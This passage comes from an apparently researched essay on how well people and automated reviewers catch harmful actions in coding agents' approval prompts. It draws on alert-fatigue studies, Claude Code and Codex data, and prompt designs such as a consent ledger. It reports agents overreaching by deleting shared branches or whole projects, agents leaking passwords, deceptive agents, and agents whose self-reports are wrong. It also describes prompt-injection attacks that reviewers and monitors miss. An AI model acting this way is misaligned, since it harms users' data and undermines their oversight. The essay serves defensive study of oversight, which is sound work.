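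The difference between the browsers suggests that design matters too, but the gap in rates can overstate how much. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a website's faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have ignored 50 percent of warnings in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. The study also excluded Chrome warnings that people could not bypass, which appeared on some important websites where they might have been more careful.

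Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), tested the design separately by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's connection warning. These users continued past 56 percent of the warnings, compared with 68 percent for Chrome's own. The researchers estimate that design, including an extra pop-up that Firefox used, explains between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers.

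### Alert fatigue in medicine

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may interact badly with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Many overrides are justified, such as when the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness.

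Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to examine whether alert fatigue happens because clinicians are overloaded with uninformative alerts or because they respond less to each alert as it becomes familiar. The data included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

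Clinicians' acceptance rates were 30 percent lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, which is the difference between accepting 20 percent and 14 percent. Acceptance rates were also 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, that share was about a quarter. Seeing more patients made no clear difference to acceptance rates.

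The researchers also tracked six new reminders from when they were introduced and found no pattern of declining acceptance. This is evidence against habituation to each reminder. But if the new reminders looked like the old ones, clinicians may have been habituated to them from the start, as in the Batman experiment. In a different study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

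The study compared clinicians without randomly assigning how many alerts each received, so those with more reminders may have had sicker patients or differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the care reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that alerts overload them.

More recent reviews also identify uninformative alerts as a cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off. A correct alert can also be useless if it appears at the wrong time. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and having no interest in an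 alert about something else.

### Rare targets

Someone who pays attention to every prompt may still miss harmful actions if they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

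In a follow-up study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rare changed people's threshold for reporting one but not their ability to tell targets from other objects. For an approval prompt, this would mean a higher c (a more lenient reviewer) with the same d'.

Becoming more lenient when harm is rare can be reasonable. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

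best c = ln(harmless actions per harmful one × cost of a wrongful denial ÷ cost of a miss) / d'

Suppose an agent takes 99 harmless actions for each harmful one, and the reviewer has a d' of 1.28. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is about 3.6, and the reviewer should catch fewer than one harmful action in 500. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful denial, the best c is 0, and the same reviewer catches 74 percent of harmful actions.

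A reviewer might settle on the lenient threshold even when misses are very harmful, because each wrongful denial delays the work immediately, while the damage from a miss may not appear until much later. Several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to get people to use a better threshold failed, but short practice periods worked. During practice, targets were common and people found out at once whether they were right. They kept the better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

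### Fewer prompts, changing prompts and harder stops

Showing fewer prompts could help with all four problems. People would see less repetition, and if most of the prompts removed are for harmless actions, a larger share of the remaining ones would deserve attention. But people can't catch a harmful action if the prompt for it has been removed.

As a rough illustration of this trade-off, suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer misses harmful requests at the same rates as the people looking for tools missed tools. With 1 percent of requests harmful, the reviewer misses 30 percent of the harmful ones and catches 7. If a filter lets 900 harmless requests run without review, 10 percent of the rest are harmful, so the miss rate falls to about 16 percent and the reviewer catches 8.4. But if the filter also lets two harmful requests run, the reviewer catches at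 most 6.7 of the remaining eight. Fewer prompts would then save a lot of time but let slightly more harm through.

Changing a prompt's appearance avoids this problem because the person still sees every request. It slowed the decline in the phone experiment, and Lin and colleagues varied their Twitter ads for the same reason. But students who saw the changing warning still accepted about a quarter of the risky apps by the end. Designers would also have to keep making new versions and give up some of the consistency that makes software easy to use. And a new look doesn't make a false alarm more informative.

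Small decorative changes seem to have little effect. When Felt and colleagues added a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning, people continued 69 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without it. A picture of a criminal lowered the figure to 66.5 percent. A copy of Firefox's warning worked better than Chrome's original, and the researchers suspect this was because of its text, layout or default button. Restyling that copy to match Google's other products made no real difference.

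Another option is to make the prompt harder to get past, though a second click is not enough. The copy of Firefox's warning required a second click, and 98 percent of people who made the first click also made the second. Twitter's extra tap put off many more people, perhaps because people cared less about retweeting a post than about reaching a website. Firefox's own warning had a third step, a pop-up with details of the error, and about 15 percent of the people who reached it turned back.

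Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger stop in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a control group or to an alert that was very difficult to override. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57 percent of the alerts in the treatment group and 14 percent in the control group.

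The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The 194 alerts in the treatment group led to 111 successful responses. At the control group's rate, they would have led to about 26, so the stop changed about 85 orders, or roughly 21 for each harmful delay the researchers found. Many of those changes may not have prevented an injury, since many patients can take both drugs safely if a doctor monitors them.

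Hospitals have also tried reserving the strongest alerts for the most serious risks, requiring a written reason for an override, and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular doctor is likely to reject. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug safety alerts, single-site studies have shown that each of these is feasible. The risk of hiding alerts is that a doctor who has been dismissing good ones out of habit would stop seeing them altogether.

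## How well do people review an agent's actions?

Programmers approve nearly every prompt from a coding agent. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent in August. These rates don't show that programmers review carelessly, because a programmer can be right to approve most commands, just as a doctor can be right to override most alerts.

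Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them. A programmer who denies 30 approves 97 percent, but that rate doesn't show how well the programmer reviewed the requests. If the 30 include all 10 harmful requests, the programmer has wrongly denied only 2 percent of the harmless ones. If the programmer picked the 30 at random, they most likely caught none of the harmful ones.

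Most approval requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI of 720 actions that would each have interrupted a Codex user for approval. An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, approved 713 of them.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, so we would expect people to reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care.

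It is also unclear why the share of denied prompts fell from 7 to 3 percent in five months. People may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Auto mode became available in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

### Avoiding the prompts

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have reduced that number. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent because a Python command can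 also delete files or send them to a stranger.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem with Codex, where frequent approval requests frustrate people and some switch to Full Access mode, which doesn't require approval.

When people turn off approval prompts in some sessions, the prompts protect them less than the catch rate in the other sessions suggests. If reviewers caught half of the harmful actions they saw, but a quarter of all harmful actions happened in sessions without prompts, they would catch about 38 percent of the total.

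People who skip prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers overseeing software agents also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the results. Reviewing afterwards works well for code the developer can still change, but not for a password the agent has already sent somewhere.

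### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study that measured how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

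The testers denied the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers denied 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
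|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would therefore catch only six more commands, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, and somebody would have to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so they did worse on the commands where a second opinion would have been most useful.

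The testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention to approval prompts as their number grows, but the people tested late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say that it randomized how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one, and someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who examines each command. The phone experiment with app permissions is better evidence that individuals become less careful, because it followed the same students for three weeks.

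### How much does the experiment show?

Anthropic designed the experiment and published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the automated reviewer doing well. The post does not list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' programming experience. With over 1,000 sessions, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points in the testers' catch rate, so the doubts are about the experiment's design.

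The testers had little reason to be careful, since none of their own files were at risk and they were being paid to work on coding tasks. A tester might have seen that a command was destructive and approved it anyway, reasonably assuming that nothing in a test environment matters. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably catch more. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than most real mistakes.

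Agents also cause harm with commands that look like part of the job. In an incident that Anthropic recorded internally, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the code when the user might have meant only the local ones. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. In an approval prompt, the command would have looked relevant to the task. The automated reviewer also does worse on unclear cases. It missed 17 percent of 52 real examples of overreach in Anthropic's own tests, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

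Anthropic did not report how often the testers denied harmless commands, which is the most serious gap. Without that rate, we can't tell whether they were bad at recognising danger or just very lenient. Claude Code users deny 3 percent of all prompts. If the testers denied harmless commands at that rate, their d' was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. Reviewers with the same d' and a c of 0 would catch 65 percent of dangerous commands, but they would also deny 35 percent of harmless ones. If the testers instead denied 13.6 percent of harmless commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, their d' was zero and they were denying commands at random.

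Data from real work are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated reviewer still missed 11 percent of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a download tool that secretly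 steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. A person reading the approval prompt would probably do no better, because the command looks like ordinary preparation.

### A game that counts wrongful denials

Data from a browser game fill part of the gap left by Anthropic's experiment. In the game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some of the commands are threats, such as one that reads the user's saved passwords for a cloud service. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays.

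The average player caught two thirds of the threats. Of all players, 35.2 percent caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About four in ten of the players who caught every threat blocked more safe commands than that, and some blocked everything. Seven percent of players approved every command. Players missed even the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, 11.7 percent of the time.

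Players caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but they knew that their job was to find threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. Each play also involved only about ten decisions, leaving little time for fatigue. The difference fits the finding from visual search research that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, though the two groups also saw different commands. The testers' situation is closer to everyday use of an agent, where harmful commands are rare and people are thinking about something else.

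### Noticing that something is wrong

Other studies from 2026 tested whether people notice problems in an agent's work when they have more information than a command. In its basic test, *Are You Sure?* showed people a single notice, and 8.6 percent noticed a risk. It also tested stronger warnings. The figure was 20 percent with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output looked suspicious. Fewer people could say what was wrong, 2.7 percent with the notice and 17.2 percent with the alert.

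Warnings seem to have helped, but everyone in the study worked with a deceptive agent, so the results can't show whether the warnings improved people's judgement or made them suspicious of everything. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the percentages less reliable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in checks did not reveal. The instructions had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

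Most of them had made an effort to check the code. The table shows how far they got with the 71 defects.

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code directly.

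In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which produces a reassuring answer without requiring them to think about what might be wrong.

Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in only half of the cases, but when they had that evidence, they recognised the defect 30 times out of 35. Finding the evidence seems to have been harder than understanding it, although the people who found it may also have been the better programmers. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The groups were small, but this suggests that knowledge helps people check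 code, even though technical experts did no better in *Are You Sure?*.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Participants also did tasks in which the built-in checks failed and revealed the defect. When the next task had a hidden defect, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a programmer who has just caught a harmful action might soon go back to approving everything.

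Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. They asked 12 employees of a technology company to complete three tasks with the agent and review the results. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong answer or outcome. One participant, ordering food, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

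In a later study with 12 participants, the same researchers tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not clearly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

All of these people spent several minutes reviewing an agent's work and could look for evidence. Someone answering an approval prompt usually spends less time and has less information.

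### Do code reviewers become careless or learn to trust agents?

Programmers also review agents' code before adding it to a shared project. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, an agent can submit a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

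Reviewers approved more as they gained experience, from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later part, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so.

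Approval rates may have risen because reviewers became habituated, or because they learned that the agents deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues favour habituation. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would still inspect the code as closely as before. Instead, these reviewers wrote fewer comments, especially the reviewers whose approval rates had risen most.

That argument is not very convincing. Reviewers usually comment when they find a problem, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Someone with good reason to trust an agent can also sensibly spend less time checking it.

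Some of the other evidence counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. The rise in approvals tracked the number of agent reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date, and the typical pull request did not get smaller. But each reviewer gains experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This fits both explanations, since reviewers could have become either careless about agents' work or justifiably confident in it.

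The typical delay between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show that people read the code for longer. Settling the question would require knowing whether the code approved later on had more defects, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality.

Even in their last reviews, these people approved fewer than half of the pull requests, compared with a 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. They were judging whether to keep finished work, so they had more reasons to reject it, and they could also comment without approving or rejecting.

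### What went wrong when agents damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, the agent had done harm, such as wiping a drive or leaking a password. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Of the losses where the report made clear whether the user could get the data back, 40 percent were at least partly permanent.

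Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had permission to act without asking, so nobody read a prompt. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the command. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must have involved both problems, leaving 25 in which an uninformative prompt was the only problem with the user's review.

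These numbers are little help in estimating how often people catch harmful actions, because when someone denies a dangerous command, there is usually nothing to report. Zhong and colleagues also had no separate category for people who saw a clear prompt and approved it without thinking, so we can't tell from the reports how much damage inattention causes.

The reports do show two ways approval prompts can fail that are unrelated to attention. One is that people turn the prompts off, often because there are so many. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its file-deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

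The prompt also shows only the command, not what it will do to the user's files, as with `npm test`. One report involved `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code is in the script.

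## What should an approval prompt show, and what should it ask of the person?

The text of a command doesn't show what the agent did earlier in the task or what any script the command runs will do. A reviewer may need to know both to judge the request.

### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example of an action that is harmful because of earlier steps. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Following instructions that an attacker planted in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

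Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To deny it for the right reason, the reviewer has to remember the restriction and know that the file contains raw rows. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

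A prompt could include a full log of the agent's actions, but the reviewer would then have to find the few entries that matter and work out how they connect. The researchers designed a prompt that makes the connection, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- *Restate the user's intent.* The prompt quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
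- *Bind the approval to the exact action.* The prompt shows the tool, file and recipient from an independent record, not from the agent's description. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again.
- *State the combined consequence.* One statement connects the pending action to the relevant history. In the example, it tells the reviewer that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.
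- *Keep every claim checkable.* The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the prompt shows any gaps in the evidence.

The prompt does not label the action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

### Keeping track of where a file came from

A separate program, the monitor, records what the agent actually does. When the agent writes a file, the monitor notes everything the agent used as input and carries over the history of each input. For a new file z′ made from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is

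history(z′) ⊇ history(z₁) ∪ … ∪ history(zₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's history contains at least everything on the right. If the agent copies invoice rows into a draft and then copies the draft into `report.csv`, the record for `report.csv` still includes the invoices. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps an input's history even if none of its content ended up in the new file.

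The monitor cannot decide the invoice case from a file's ancestry alone, because a file of totals also comes from raw invoices. It has to consider how the agent derived the file as well. It compares the expected effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

In a scripted test of 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations with the full record, but only 48 without the links between files and 51 when parts of the record were missing. These misses also affect human review, because the prompt can't describe a consequence the monitor hasn't found.

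### Did the extra information improve decisions?

The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful actions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's restriction and a log in time order. The fourth, called the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

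In the table, d' and c follow from the approval rates.

| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

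Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more facts. Harmful approvals fell by a further 8.3 percentage points when the same facts were organised into a ledger, or 7.9 points after adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios. The 95 percent interval for the adjusted figure runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

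With the last prompt, people were both better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and stricter than with the first. They caught 76 percent of harmful actions, up from 45 percent, and wrongly denied 14 percent of harmless ones, up from 8 percent. If the people with the short description had been no better at telling the two apart (a d' of 1.26) but strict enough to deny 14 percent of harmless actions, they would have caught about 57 percent of the harmful ones. On this calculation, 12 points of the 31-point gain in harmful actions caught come from strictness and 19 from better judgement.

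The evidence for greater strictness is stronger, though. If we treat all the decisions as independent, the fall in c is about four times its standard error, while the rise in d' is slightly less than twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made 12 decisions.

It made sense for reviewers to be stricter in this study, where half of the actions were harmful. The drawbacks would be greater in ordinary use. If the same rates held for 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, reviewers shown the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions than reviewers shown the short description, but would also wrongly deny about 58 more actions. At the median times, reviewing would take 9.2 hours instead of 4.5. The extra time and wrongful denials might be worthwhile when an agent sends files outside a company, but hardly when it runs tests.

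The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, not people supervising their own agents, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The ledger also did no better than the log for violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

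### Clearer records can create false confidence

A well-organised record can also make people too sure of a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, using three kinds of summary of its finished work. They recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

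They next tested a display that added this checklist to the agent's full record, and it did not clearly improve accuracy. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it, though with so few people the size of that difference is very uncertain.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The ledger avoids this problem by taking its facts from an independent monitor. People's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But the ledger study assumed that the consequence statements were correct. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one, and the study's researchers call for that experiment.

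### Showing what a command does

A file's history doesn't help much when a command's effects depend on a script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The command deletes only the build folder in one project, but it deletes the source code and its history in another project whose settings define "clean" differently.

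The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there with the network disconnected. It reduces a long technical trace to a short report of the files that changed, any passwords or keys the command read, and any attempts to connect to the internet. A language model then decides whether these effects fit the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

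Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which the command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper, and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless twins. Giving the reviewer the command's observed effects reduced both harm and wrongful blocking, while giving the reviewer a prediction of those effects reduced only harm.

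A person might not use the report as well as the model did, but the result shows that observed effects can distinguish two commands with identical text. The method can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out, so for those actions the prompt has to show facts such as the recipient, the amount and where an attachment came from instead.

A prompt should also describe the effects concretely. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes a study of malware warnings in which people ignored a general message that a page might harm their computer, but paid attention to a message that the page would try to install software to steal their bank details. Similarly, "deletes 214 source files, with no backup" should work better than "this command may be destructive", as long as the number is right.

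The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises people to ask five questions before approving anything they did not write. Which files, accounts or computers does the command touch? Does it name an exact target or use a broad pattern? Can they reverse it? Could it reveal a password? Could a read-only command provide the same information? Software could answer some of these in the prompt, so the reviewer wouldn't have to remember the list or work out the answers every time.

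### Typing and waiting

The best evidence on making people type or wait before they approve comes from security dialogs. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked online workers to review games on websites. One site appeared to need a software plugin, and a dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". Some people saw an ordinary dialog. Others saw the publisher's name in yellow on black, or an animated highlight that led to the name, with or without a five-second delay. Another group had to retype the name and could not paste it.

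| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 0.07 |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Animated highlight | 43% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Animated highlight and delay | 31% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 0.70 |

The d' values, calculated from the installation rates, suggest that drawing attention to the publisher's name accounted for nearly all of the improvement in people's ability to tell suspicious software from genuine software. Adding a delay to the animated highlight reduced installations of both kinds by 10 or 11 percentage points. Retyping reduced suspicious installations as much as the delay did, and its d' was about the same as that of the highlight alone.

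In a second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, 51 percent of people granted full access and 57 percent allowed the cookie. When people had to retype the permission, only 7 percent granted full access, but only 23 percent allowed the harmless cookie. Only 58 people saw the retyping version. Lengthening the delay from five to ten seconds reduced harmless approvals at least as much as risky ones.

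Extra effort looks more useful once people have seen the same dialog many times. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss dialogs as fast as they could for two and a half minutes. A field that had shown only a running count then changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The first time this instruction appeared, 14 percent of people with the ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 15 percent with yellow on black, 59 percent with an animated highlight and delay, and 73 percent with retyping. The dialogs had nothing to do with security, and people tired of retyping had an extra reason to try "No".

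In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with a comparison group that had seen the dialog fewer times. When people had no aid, the proportion who responded to the change fell to about a third with more repetition. Repetition did not reduce the response to the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

This suggests that a typed confirmation should require a detail that changes with each request, such as the folder the agent will delete or the amount it will pay, instead of a fixed word like "DELETE". But nobody has tested either version on approvals of an agent's actions, and retyping the wrong detail could be useless. In the invoice example, a reviewer who carefully typed the auditor's address would be checking a detail that was already correct.

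### Writing a reason or answering a question

No published experiment tests whether making people write a reason improves their approvals of an agent's actions. In Fazio's experiment, explaining each headline made people more selective about sharing, but people left many one-word comments in Twitter's comment box. If an approval prompt required a reason, people could easily type "ok" or "needed for task".

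Which answer takes more effort also matters. People will probably be stricter if they have to give a reason for approving an action, and more lenient if they have to give a reason for denying it. Claude Code's prompt leans towards leniency, because approving takes one keystroke, while denying ends the agent's turn unless the programmer types an explanation.

Another option is to ask about the action's consequence, for example, "What data will the auditor receive?" In the closest test, Ghosh and colleagues asked people about the failure of a key step in a plan, and this did not reduce over-reliance. But their question was about failure, while a reviewer needs to know what will happen if the action works as the agent intends. Their question also had no right or wrong answer, so people could not learn from it that they had misunderstood the plan.

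A question with a checkable answer might work better. Chen and Gero catalogued 73 earlier designs for adding friction to AI tools, including one that makes people answer questions about highlighted parts of AI-written code before they can use it. An approval prompt could ask similar questions about a file's contents or a command's effects, but whether this would help with approvals is unknown.

Prompts that demand more effort take more time and can do other harm, such as the delayed treatment in the hospital alert trial. People may also choose an easier setting if they can. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for spending less time online, and found that people typically began with demanding interventions and gradually moved towards easier ones. A company that wants staff to retype the recipient of every large payment should probably not make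 this optional. But if it demands the same effort for every command, staff have a strong reason to turn the prompts off.

### Answers other than yes and no

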